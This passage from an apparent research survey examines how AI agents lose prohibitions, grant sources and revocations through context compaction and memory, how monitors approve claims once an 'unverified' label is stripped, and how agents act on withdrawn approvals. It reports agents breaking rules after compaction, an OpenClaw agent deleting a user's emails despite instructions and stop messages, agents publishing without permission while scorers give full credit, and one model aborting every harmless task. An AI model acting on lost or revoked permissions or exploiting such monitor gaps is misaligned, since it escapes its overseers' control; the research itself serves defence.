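These figures are worst cases because they allow for every possible combination of grants, while real organisations use only a few. A plain list of 1,500 grants among 1,000 principals, using about 20 bits to identify each grant, takes about 30,000 bits, or less than 4 kilobytes. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that an ordinary ledger would be impractically large.

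Multiplying by *r* also assumes that each right can be in any state regardless of the others. If permission to edit always includes permission to read, or if people receive ten rights together as part of a job, many combinations cannot occur and the system needs less memory than *r* separate rights would. The model also leaves out features of real systems such as expiry dates, groups and denials, and it lets anyone who may use a right pass it on. Choi and colleagues count one extra state for histories that have already broken the rules. They show that a service which rejects a bad request and carries on doesn't need this state, but still needs all the others if it reports whether each command succeeded.

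The ledger in their experiments also differs slightly from this graph model, because it follows the named-parent rule and the graph follows the surviving-chain rule. Choi and colleagues prove that the two agree for histories in which each delegated grant has only one possible parent, no grant starts or expires partway through, and nobody who has passed the right on keeps it through another route after the parent grant fails. The export example meets these conditions because the export agent, though it may have two sources for its right, does not pass it on.

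### Allowing fewer grantors

An organisation has less to remember if it limits how many grantors each principal may have for a right. With a limit of one, each of ten principals has either no grantor or one of ten possible grantors. Those 11 possibilities take about 3.5 bits per principal to record, or at most about 35 bits in all. The number of bits needed is slightly lower, because this count includes impossible arrangements, such as two agents who hold the right only from each other. Choi and colleagues' exact formula gives about 3.6 billion possible states, which take just under 32 bits.

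The table applies their formulas to ten principals and one right under a cascading rule, with results rounded to the nearest bit. If each principal can have at most two grantors, it has either no grantor, one of 10 single grantors, or one of 45 pairs. Recording which of these 56 possibilities holds takes about 5.8 bits per principal, or about 58 bits for all ten.

| Most grantors allowed per principal | Bits needed (upper bound) | Bits that one reachability table can conceal (lower bound) |
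|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | 22 |
| 3 | 75 | 33 |
| No limit | 100 | 45 |

With a limit of Δ grantors, the storage requirement grows as *r*NΔ log₂(*e*N/Δ), up to a constant factor, where *e* is about 2.718. Choi and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, so no method of storing the grants can improve on that growth rate.

The reachability table is enough to determine what survives a revocation only if each principal is limited to one grantor. Each principal's grants then form a single line back to the owner, and the table shows the order of that line. Allowing even a second grantor brings back the problem in the export example.

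Limiting the record to one grantor removes the protection that a second grant provides. With both G2 and G3 in force, the export agent can lose either and keep the right. If the system may record only one of them, withdrawing the recorded grant ends the right, whichever one it is.

Choi and colleagues describe two versions of the rule. In the strict version, the system rejects G3 while G2 is in force, so the administrator at least learns that the grant failed. In the other, the system accepts the command but does nothing, and the export agent still depends on the manager agent. The administrator may then believe the export agent has its own grant and be surprised when revoking G1 stops the export.

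A single grantor is probably enough for an agent that one manager starts for one job, and it makes the effect of a revocation easy to predict. Having a single grantor works less well for a backup service that two departments rely on, since either department might remove the only recorded grant without knowing that the other still needed the service. An administrator can move an agent from one grantor to another by withdrawing the old grant and then making the new one, though this causes a short interruption.

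### Deciding from incomplete information

The analysis so far requires the system to be right every time. Choi and colleagues also ask how often the system must be wrong if it keeps only part of the information it needs.

Suppose there are *m* yes-or-no facts about past grants, such as whether each of the 45 possible shortcuts exists. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. Before the relevant fact is revealed, the system produces a summary that carries at most *b* bits of information about the facts. A later revocation and question then depend on one fact, chosen at random.

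Choi and colleagues state the lower limit on the average error in terms of binary entropy, *h*(*p*), which measures in bits how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is:

```
h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

average error ≥ h⁻¹(1 − b/m)     for b up to m
```

The value of *h* is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for an even chance. The inverse, *h*⁻¹, converts an amount of uncertainty back into an error rate between 0 and 1/2.

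The *m* facts together start with *m* bits of uncertainty. The summary removes at most *b* bits, so on average at least 1 − *b*/*m* bits remain per fact. Anyone who can guess a fact with error rate *p* has at most *h*(*p*) bits of uncertainty left about it. Because *h* is concave, spreading the errors unevenly across facts cannot bring the average error rate below the limit.

If the summary retains half the needed information, half a bit of uncertainty remains per fact. Since *h*(0.11) is about 0.5, the system must be wrong at least about 11% of the time. The minimum error rate is 50% if the summary retains none of the information, and about 1.3% if it retains nine tenths.

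The 11% minimum is lower than the 25% error rate of a system that stores half the facts exactly and guesses the rest. An encoding can do better than that system by keeping a little information about every fact. *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* proves a bound of the same form for recovering any one of many stored bits, and gives encodings for non-quantum bits that nearly reach it. A readable summary that names some grants and omits others is much more like storing some facts exactly and guessing the rest, so its error rate is likely to be well above the minimum.

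An agent cannot lower this limit by reasoning further from only the summary, the question and general knowledge of the rules. Thinking for longer, checking its work or taking a vote among several attempts will not establish whether a particular grant existed. The agent can find out by reading the ledger or the original conversation, because this gives it new information.

The quantity *b* is not a limit on the length of the summary. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can in principle carry almost 17 bits, so a 256-token summary can carry more than 4,000 bits, which is more than enough for the 45 shortcuts. But a summary of the same length could be entirely about the export schedule and carry no information about grants. In some of their experiments, Choi and colleagues limit the text a model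 works from to a set number of tokens, but for this reason they do not use those limits as values of *b*. The formula cannot give a prediction for a summary from its length alone.

In small cases, a record of who granted a right to whom is seldom too long to keep. For one right, an owner and ten principals, 100 bits can record which of the possible grants have been made, and 13 typed characters normally take up more space than that. The export example depends on one additional fact, that the organisation also granted the right to the export agent directly, which a single sentence can record. A summary several paragraphs long has room for that sentence, so lack of space alone cannot explain leaving it out.

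## How a summary can lose a prohibition or the source of a permission

A summary may leave out a grant or a ban because its writer has other priorities. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that compactors, the models or programs that shorten a conversation, are meant to keep a task going. They preserve its goal, current state and next steps. These categories don't include a rule from the start of the job or the name of whoever made a claim.

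### One message log, four losses

Suppose the export agent's context contains these messages about its job.

| Date | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Oct | manager agent | You may export customer data until 31 October (grant G2). |
| 6 Oct | organisation | Never export the records of customers under 18. |
| 7 Oct | email from a supplier | Please send exports to our new server from now on. |
| 8 Oct | scheduling agent | UNVERIFIED: finance has approved adding payment details. |
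| 9 Oct | organisation | We have revoked G1, our grant to the manager agent. |

The context fills up, and a model replaces the messages with this summary:

> The export agent may export customer data until 31 October. Exports go to the supplier's new server. Finance has approved adding payment details. The next step is to run the full export.

An agent that has the original messages should refuse to export the records of customers under 18. The summary omits that restriction, so an agent that has only the summary exports those records with the rest.

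The email of 7 October shows that the new destination was the supplier's idea. An agent that can see this should send nothing there until the manager agent confirms it. The summary repeats the claim without its source, so the destination looks like part of the job.

The scheduling agent had marked the approval from finance as unverified. The summary dropped that label, so the agent reading it adds the payment details instead of waiting for someone to check. Naming the scheduling agent as the source would not have been enough, because a reader still couldn't tell whether anyone had confirmed the approval.

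The summary also leaves out the revocation notice of 9 October. A revocation cancels an earlier message without changing its wording. The grant of 5 October still comes from the manager agent and names a period that has not ended. The summary repeats that grant accurately, so comparing the two would reveal no mistake. But the export agent's right ended with G1 unless another grant supports it, and the agent should otherwise refuse the whole export.

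The claim that an agent would go ahead in this last case is an inference. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) states its premise, that information discarded by a compaction no longer reaches the model later in the session. The closest experiments on compaction removed standing rules, not genuine revocation notices. The case also differs from the paired histories of Choi and colleagues, in which the revocation arrives later and the missing detail concerns an earlier grant.

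### Rules that disappear during compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each test session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long run of harmless work follows, then a request the agent can satisfy only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so the result does not depend on a model's judgment. Seven models attempted nine such tasks three times each under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

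No model broke the rule when it was in full view, but after one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so 59% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 19% and GLM-5.1 never. When Chen left out the rule from the start, the overall rate was 47%, so compaction undid roughly two thirds of the rule's effect.

For five of the models, Chen also had another model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where the summary left it out. Some of these episodes involved deliberate manipulation, so the 38% is not the rate for ordinary compaction alone.

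A summary without the rule may also be worse in other ways, and those could have caused the violations. To check this, Chen added the rule to the same summary, and GLM-5.1's violation rate fell from 60% to zero. The model also committed no violations when given the full conversation, but that was only 5,900 tokens, so we can't infer much about very long conversations.

Chen then had three models write summaries for one another. The table shows how often each acting model broke the rule. Each figure is based on 15 trials.

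| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summarising model drives the failure and the acting model does not, but the table only partly supports this. GLM's good record did depend on its own summaries, because it broke the rule in about half the trials when it worked from any other model's. But the acting model also matters. Working from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did. A cautious acting model can reduce the damage, though it cannot find out what the missing rule was.

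Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model could not have inferred. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or an approved region, and by 6 points for prohibitions on actions such as deleting a production database, which models often refuse to do anyway. Grants and revocations resemble the company-specific rules, because a model cannot learn from its training whether the organisation revoked G1 last Friday.

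The rule's position also mattered. Chen put the same company rules in several places and compacted the conversation. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and was left intact by the compaction. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool's output. Putting rules in the system message suits those an operator knows in advance, but a revocation usually happens partway through a job, and the agent may learn of it from an ordinary message or a tool result.

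The 30% figure also depends on how much the software compresses the text. Chen used a tight word limit in the main experiment. In a separate test, violations occurred in 7% of episodes with a 300-word limit and 28% with a 15-word limit. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. The experiment is good evidence that compaction can remove a rule an agent was obeying, but it can't show how often this will happen to an organisation's own agents.

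Chen also found that someone who can place text where the agent will read it can make a rule more likely to be lost.

### The OpenClaw inbox

A case from February 2026 suggests that the same thing happens outside the laboratory. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected an agent on the open-source platform OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages without approval. She explained that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction" (Willison, 2026).

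Published accounts, including the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), attribute this diagnosis to Yue herself. She was not certain of every part of it. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

Compaction also can't fully explain what happened, because Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop and it carried on. A compaction before those messages could not have removed them. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent later acknowledged that it had "violated" her instructions. That doesn't show it still had the original instruction while it was deleting the emails, because it would have learned from her complaints what it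 had done wrong.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the central part of the incident under controlled conditions. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox and told it to suggest deletions but not carry them out. After compaction, the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not give it permission to delete anything. It had deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30.

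The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction had disappeared (37%). The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session they describe in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. Restoring a lost rule may not be enough if the summary has made the forbidden action the next step.

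### Putting the rule back

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps a copy of each rule outside the part of the conversation that the software compacts. After every compaction, the software reinserts the rule word for word and checks that it is there. With pinning, no model broke a rule in the main experiment. The pinned text averaged only about 47 tokens.

A pinned rule could make an agent refuse too much, so Chen also tested permitted versions of the same actions, such as an email to a colleague inside the company. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of these permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the conversation but not pinned.

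The software must first identify what to pin. This was easy in Chen's sessions because each had one clearly stated rule. Wang and colleagues studied a harder task, finding rules in conversations of about 100,000 tokens. They call these rules side constraints, which are instructions from the user that limit how an agent may do a job and apply until the user changes or withdraws them. The compactors they tested kept 17% of these constraints on average. The category includes style preferences, so the figure is not specific to prohibitions.

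Asking the compactor to watch for such instructions helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of them in long, multi-turn chats. A separate extraction step, which collects the constraints and attaches them to the finished summary, kept 90% in the same setting. This probably helps because the constraints no longer compete with the state of the task for space in the summary.

In one set of agent sessions, the compactors preserved roughly 90% of constraints when conversations were 10,000 tokens long, and a smaller share as conversations grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so those of longer conversations had to fit more material into the same space.

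Shortening a conversation can remove constraints even when nothing is rewritten. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, every constraint from the start of the conversation disappeared. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an overview of this research, suggests instead that constraints are lost through rewriting and not through shortening. That may be true of software that deletes old tool results and leaves the user's messages alone.

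An agent can reread a rule that is also saved in a file. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that when people work with an agent interactively, many of their instructions are recorded only in the conversation. Yue's instruction about her inbox seems to have been one of these.

### Claims that lose their source

An agent may save a claim to long-term memory without recording who made it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, use the term "authority collapse" for the resulting failure, in which a system keeps a claim but drops the facts about its source that limited how the claim could be used. For instance, a user may tell an agent that she lives in Seattle, or the agent may find this in a third party's report. Either way, the stored note can read "The user lives in Seattle", although only her own statement would justify changing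 her profile.

AuthMem-Bench measures this with 350 pairs of conversations derived from 50 customer-service histories. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim directly. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source that can't authorize its later use, such as an external document or a suggestion by the assistant. In a later task, the agent receives the same request in both cases and has to take a detail missing from the request from memory. It should make a particular tool call if the user supplied that detail, and must not make the call otherwise.

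They tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products. Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, where one case among 350 unauthorized claims was enough to count. In those 48 combinations, it occurred in 2.6% to 44.3% of the unauthorized claims.

The remaining combination had a perfect score because it failed to store any of the 350 unauthorized claims. Across all 49 combinations, the systems omitted 74.0% of unauthorized claims, stored 17.8% as though the source had more authority than it did, and stored 8.2% with the limits intact. The systems therefore lost the limits on more than two thirds of the unauthorized claims they stored.

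A system can therefore have a low rate of authority collapse simply because it forgets a lot. Zhan and colleagues showed this by telling the models to keep the claim, without telling them whether its source had authority. The models then stored 83.5% of unauthorized claims, up from 25.3%, and the rate of authority collapse rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When the models were also told to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it, they stored almost as many claims, but the rate of authority collapse fell to 9.9%.

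Forgetting is also safe only for some kinds of information. An agent that forgets an unauthorized claim of permission will not act on it, but one that forgets a prohibition or a revocation may do what the message was meant to prevent. AuthMem-Bench tests for unauthorized claims, so a forgetful memory does well on it, but the same memory might lose the revocation notice of 9 October. Forgetting has an ordinary drawback too, since the systems failed to store 38.5% of the claims that users had stated directly.

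### Labels for stored memories

Zhan and colleagues next gave seven models the stored claims directly, to see what agents do once a memory has lost its source. The models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of unauthorized cases and the required action in 49.4% of authorized ones. They could hardly tell the cases apart, because the text of the memory was the same in both.

Describing the source in the text of the memory reduced unauthorized actions to 40.5%. A separate label stating whether the source had authority reduced them to 5.8%, and using both reduced them to 2.7%. The labels did not make the models less likely to do permitted work, whereas a general warning that memories might be unreliable reduced both forbidden and required actions to about 26%.

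The researchers supplied these labels, so they were correct. In a more realistic test, the agent wrote, stored and retrieved its own memories. One model identified which message supported each memory, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. The agent took unauthorized actions in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 permitted tasks without labels and 140 with them.

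The result is encouraging, but Zhan and colleagues had used some of the 350 pairs to choose the models for this test. On the 70 pairs they had set aside, labels reduced unauthorized actions from 10 to zero, though the true rate could still be about 4%. Labels also can't restore claims that the system never stored, which is partly why the agent completed only 40% of the permitted tasks.

Compaction can obscure who made each statement in a conversation. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. Software that checks user messages for the user's wishes may then mistake a sentence from a document for the user's own. Fei and colleagues propose keeping the user's original messages separately for permission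 decisions, while the agent works from the summary.

### Approvals that nobody verified

Some agent systems use a monitor, a model that approves or refuses another agent's actions. The monitor often receives only a short note about the action, not the original conversation. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested what happens when such a note no longer marks a claimed approval as unverified.

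Hu wrote 40 requests that a monitor should refuse or refer to someone else unless authorization is verified. One was to give a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each request came with one of four notes. One note made no claim about authorization, one read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized", and two stated that the action was authorized, either with no label or with the label "VERIFIED". The table shows approval rates for five of the eleven monitors.

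| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No label | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the first three monitors, removing the label made an unchecked approval almost as persuasive as a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B approved nearly everything that came with a claim of authorization, even when the note marked the claim as unverified. Five of the eleven monitors responded clearly to the label, and preserving it would do little for the other six.

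The label also did not make monitors better at telling which requests were harmless. Llama-3.1-8B approved 70% of Hu's 16 harmless requests without the label but only 40% with it.

Nine of the monitors were small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger ones. In this test, the words "Planner-Agent asserts that" disappeared along with "UNVERIFIED", so the monitor lost the source of the claim as well as its status. Hu also ran a version on two existing collections of harmful or unsafe requests. In that version, the note still attributed the claim to a supervisor and lost only the label, and approval rose by 7 points on one collection and 11 on the other. The effect may have been smaller because the attribution survived, or because a monitor would refuse many of these requests on other grounds.

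Ordinary software can unintentionally remove the label that marks a claim as unverified. Hu passed unverified claims through a summarising model and then a model that compressed the summary for memory, and gave the output to three monitors. The monitors' approval rates for risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81%. The memory step usually did more damage. Five summarising models lost the unverified status in 10% to 13% of sampled outputs, while five memory compressors lost it in 36% to 90%.

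A better summarising model kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the two monitors that Hu tested with it still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. Its summaries tended to state the authorization first and add at the end that verification was not available, so readers could no longer easily tell which claim that caveat qualified.

Hu tried telling the monitors to accept only verified authorization. This worked for two of the Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many harmless requests whose authorization was marked as verified. Storing the status in a structured data field was no more reliable when a model rewrote the whole note. In that test, one summarising model preserved the field in 85% to 88% of cases and another in only 10%. Hu therefore recommends carrying the status separately, attached to the claim it describes, where the monitor can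 read it directly. Hu does not build or test such a system in the paper.

### Keeping rules and labels current

Pinning and labelling preserve what was true when the software stored it, which is a problem when someone later revokes a grant. If the software pins the manager agent's message of 5 October, the agent will see G2 again after every compaction, including those after 9 October. A label on that message would correctly identify the manager agent as its source, but the label alone would not show that the manager agent had since lost the right. Either measure could make the old grant look more trustworthy than it would in an ordinary summary.

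The software therefore has to update the stored copy when a revocation arrives. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* provides some indirect evidence that this works. It describes an experiment on memories of changing facts. Once earlier facts had reversed, systems that only added new entries did worse than systems with no memory, while systems that revoked contradicted entries remained accurate. Those entries were facts, not permissions. A revocation of G1 does not openly contradict G2, so software that checks for contradictions could miss the connection unless it also has a record that G2 depends on G1.

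*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes storing grants as separate records. Revoking a grant would delete its record, and the change would apply from the next attempt to use the memory. The paper does not evaluate this part of the design.

If any message in the conversation can lift a pinned rule, the rule offers little protection. Chen concludes that changes to pinned rules should arrive through a trusted channel outside the text the model reads. The software must also detect when a message, such as a cancellation, is missing. Fei and colleagues' design counts the user's messages as they arrive and rejects any later copy of the record that leaves one out.

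## Acting on an approval that has since been withdrawn

An agent can act without permission even if the record of its permissions was complete and accurate when the agent read it. At nine o'clock the export agent reads the ledger, which correctly shows G1 and G2 in force. While the agent prepares the export, the organisation revokes G1. At ten past nine the agent sends its request to the outside service. Compaction has removed nothing from its context, but the record there still shows G1 in force.

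A stale approval was valid when the agent read it but is no longer valid when the agent acts. It may be a standing grant such as G2 or one person's consent to a single action. Pinning or labelling the ledger entry would not help, because the agent needs to know about a withdrawal that happened after it last checked.

An export that runs after a revocation can result from either a stale approval or a lost history. An investigator can tell which by checking whether the agent ever received the revocation. If it didn't, the agent acted on a stale approval, but if it received the revocation and a compaction then dropped it, the agent lost part of its history.

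### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to release a new version of a program. After the agent reads the approval for the release, the approval service revokes it, and no other approval exists. The service that receives the release checks that the files, the destination and the specification are unchanged. They are, so the release goes out against the owner's wishes.

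The check misses the revocation because the approval and the files have different owners, and either can change without the other. An approval may also lapse because the item it covers has changed, even though nobody withdrew it. For example, someone who approved a change to version 7 of a support ticket has not seen version 8. An action may still be authorized after one approval is lost, if another, such as G3, covers it.

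Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in ordinary agent work. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software, and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and were not tests of planted instructions. In 56 of the 66, an earlier call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. These are opportunities for error involving the state of files and messages, not approvals, but an agent that reads an approval and acts on it later has the same kind of gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes later work that found this kind of gap in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

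### Approvals that never covered the action

An agent with approval to update ticket 42 may send a request that changes ticket 99. The approval is still in force and neither ticket has changed, so rereading the approval just before acting would reveal nothing new. This mistake is about the approval's scope and can happen without any delay. To catch it, the system has to compare the request with what the approval allows.

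Santos-Grueiro found both kinds of failure in 17 security advisories, the public notices in which software makers describe a flaw and its fix. The advisories cover OpenClaw, Claude Code and the AI code editor Cursor. In 12 of them, the product ran something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed between the approval and the run. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after something had changed.

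One of the 12 involves an operator who manages several machines through OpenClaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), OpenClaw asked the operator to approve a command but did not tie the approval to a particular machine, so someone could use an approval meant for one machine to run the command on another. The fix stores the machine's identity with the approval and prevents the command from running anywhere else. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025), the approval in another of the 12 was too vague because an installation dialog in Cursor left out the arguments of the command it was about to run. Even a user who read the dialog carefully could not know what they were approving.

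GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes an example from the other group. A caller could ask OpenClaw for approval to run `sh ./script.sh`, which executes whatever the file contains, and then rewrite the file after receiving approval. Because the text of the command hadn't changed, OpenClaw ran the new contents under the old approval.

The fix saved a snapshot of the script at the time of approval and refused to run the command if the file no longer matched. This kind of check catches changes only in the things its designers thought to include. The first version, on 7 March 2026, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds, but a reviewer found a day later that it missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. The complete fix followed on 9 March.

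The two groups are not always easy to tell apart. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), a Cursor user approves a harmless entry for a tool server, and an attacker later replaces its command with a malicious one. Cursor did not ask for approval again. Santos-Grueiro counts this among the five because the entry changed after approval. But Check Point Research found that Cursor had tied the approval to the entry's name alone, so one could equally say that it never covered any particular command.

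Only one of the five comes close to a withdrawn permission. OpenClaw could queue an action for later delivery to a machine, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026) reports that OpenClaw did not check the action against the current policy when delivering it. A queued action could therefore run under the old policy even after an operator had tightened it. In the other four, what changed was the script, the Cursor entry, the program a command's name referred to, or the folder a link pointed to.

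Jenkins, a widely used system that automatically builds and tests software, offers a clearer case of revocation, though it is not an AI agent. An administrator can approve a build script and later revoke the approval. In a security advisory, Jenkins (2024) disclosed that two of its plugins did not check for approval when a user repeated an earlier build or restarted one partway through. Users could therefore run a script after its approval had been revoked, which both plugins now prevent. Scripts that had never been approved were unaffected, presumably because they had no earlier build to repeat.

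The advisories show that these failures occur in products people use, but not how often they occur. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro did the sorting. A language model that independently applied the same rules made the same decision in 18 of 21 cases about which advisories to include.

### When permission changes during a task

Advisories about software flaws don't show whether a careful agent would notice that it no longer had permission. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 made-up tasks, in which an agent reads a record, prepares a change and writes it to a service. The instructions allowed the agent to make the change only while its approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held.

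After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner of a relevant fact changed it by withdrawing the approval, altering the record the approval depended on, or cancelling the agent's branch of work. In one version of the test, the agent was not told of the change. In another, the result of the preparation step included a factual notice of the change. In a third, the agent received no notice but had a tool for checking the current status. Each task had two such changes, which gives 36 runs per model in each version. A separate program judged every write from the services' logs, without reading any of the model's text.

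The table shows how often each model completed the task through an unauthorized change when the service itself did not check permission. The last column shows in how many of the runs with the status tool the model used that tool after the change. The figures for Claude Fable 5 cover only the runs in which its provider answered every request.

| Model | Silent change | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool after the change |
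|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

The first column overstates the models' fault. In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the agent's branch of work, and none of the agent's tools could show this. Anyone who completed the task in those runs acted without authority, however careful they were. These are also the runs most like a revocation, so the silent test mainly confirms that an agent cannot respond to a revocation it hasn't been told about, and provides little evidence of how a model judges a withdrawn approval.

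The other 14 changes are a fairer test, because the agent could have discovered them by rereading the record or waiting for an unfinished step. Gemma still completed the action without authority in 13 of these cases, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. Fable did so in 6 of 11 answered runs. Even the stronger models therefore acted on old information more than half the time.

The samples are small, with each of the 18 tasks run only once per condition. Even Sonnet's zero out of 36 after a notice is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The results for Fable also come from a selected set of tasks, because Anthropic's interface refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs in the whole study under a category meant for cyber misuse, including every run of three tasks and none of six others. Santos-Grueiro, the study's only author, designed the permission check that the paper recommends and wrote the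 rules for judging the agents, but others can recount the results from the published run records.

### Which models stop when told

Notices worked well for the three stronger models. After a notice, GPT made one unauthorized change in 36 runs, and Fable and Sonnet made none. GPT still finished 11 of the 36 tasks in a permitted way, for instance by getting current information before making the change.

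Two runs of the same task may differ before the notice arrives, so the raw counts could still mislead. Santos-Grueiro therefore compared pairs of runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the change and the notice came before any write. Unauthorized completions fell from 17 to 0 in GPT's 20 pairs, from 15 to 0 in Fable's 19 and from 29 to 0 in Sonnet's 34. They fell from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22 pairs and from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32, so Gemma went ahead in a quarter of the cases where it had been told in time.

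Santos-Grueiro got different results from a simpler test of 54 tasks, in which software had already checked the pending action and reported the outcome. The model only had to choose whether to go ahead or abort, and could not check again. When the software reported that a required fact was no longer valid, Qwen still went ahead in 207 of 215 cases, GPT in 4, and Gemma and Sonnet in none. Fable went ahead in 8 of the 128 cases that its provider answered. Gemma evidently can obey an explicit warning, but it did so less reliably when the warning arrived in the middle of a longer job.

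In that test, GPT also aborted all 54 harmless versions of the tasks, often asking for a further check that the test did not allow, and Sonnet aborted 32. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the flagged cases. The service tasks are more informative because they let a model check again and continue. GPT completed all 72 of its service runs in which nothing changed, so its good response to notices did not come from a general reluctance to act.

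### Which models ask

A status tool helps only if the model uses it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked the status in a third of its runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 30 to 22. Gemma checked it in six runs and Qwen in none, so the tool made almost no difference to either.

Whether GPT checks that an approval still holds may depend on the task. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents built with OpenHands, an open-source coding system, fixed two old bugs in Requests, a software library. They had to edit the code, test it, save the result and publish it to production, the live version. The instructions named a command for checking whether the production approval was still in force, and said to publish to staging, a separate trial version, if it was not.

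GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs, four per model, when the approval was silently revoked after the agent had read it and the publishing service checked only file versions. In another 12 runs, the revocation was still silent but the service did check permission, and no agent used the status command before first trying to publish. When the agents could see the revocation, they published to staging instead in all 12 runs. The three models understood the rule and followed it when they could see that the approval had been revoked, but they did not check whether it was still in force.

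With two bugs and two attempts at each, the coding test can't give a reliable rate. Most of the Qwen and Gemma runs failed before the publishing step, so the test shows almost nothing about whether those two models respect a revocation.

An organisation could require agents to query a grant's status just before every consequential action, rather than let the model decide whether to check. The query must also cover any grants on which G2 depends, because checking G2 alone would miss the revocation of G1. Notice of the revocation might also fail to reach the export agent, because the organisation would naturally notify the manager agent, to which it made G1.

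### Full marks for an unauthorized change

In the coding test, every program the three stronger models published passed its tests, including the 12 published without permission. A developer who looked only at the test results would not have noticed that those 12 lacked permission.

Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in τ-bench, an established set of simulated customer-service tasks. The study used three τ-bench retail tasks, in which a customer wants to change an address, return an item or cancel an order. It added a permission for the agent to act on the customer's account and, in some runs, withdrew it immediately before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the change after the withdrawal in all three of their runs, and τ-bench's official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit. Qwen did so once and also received full credit.

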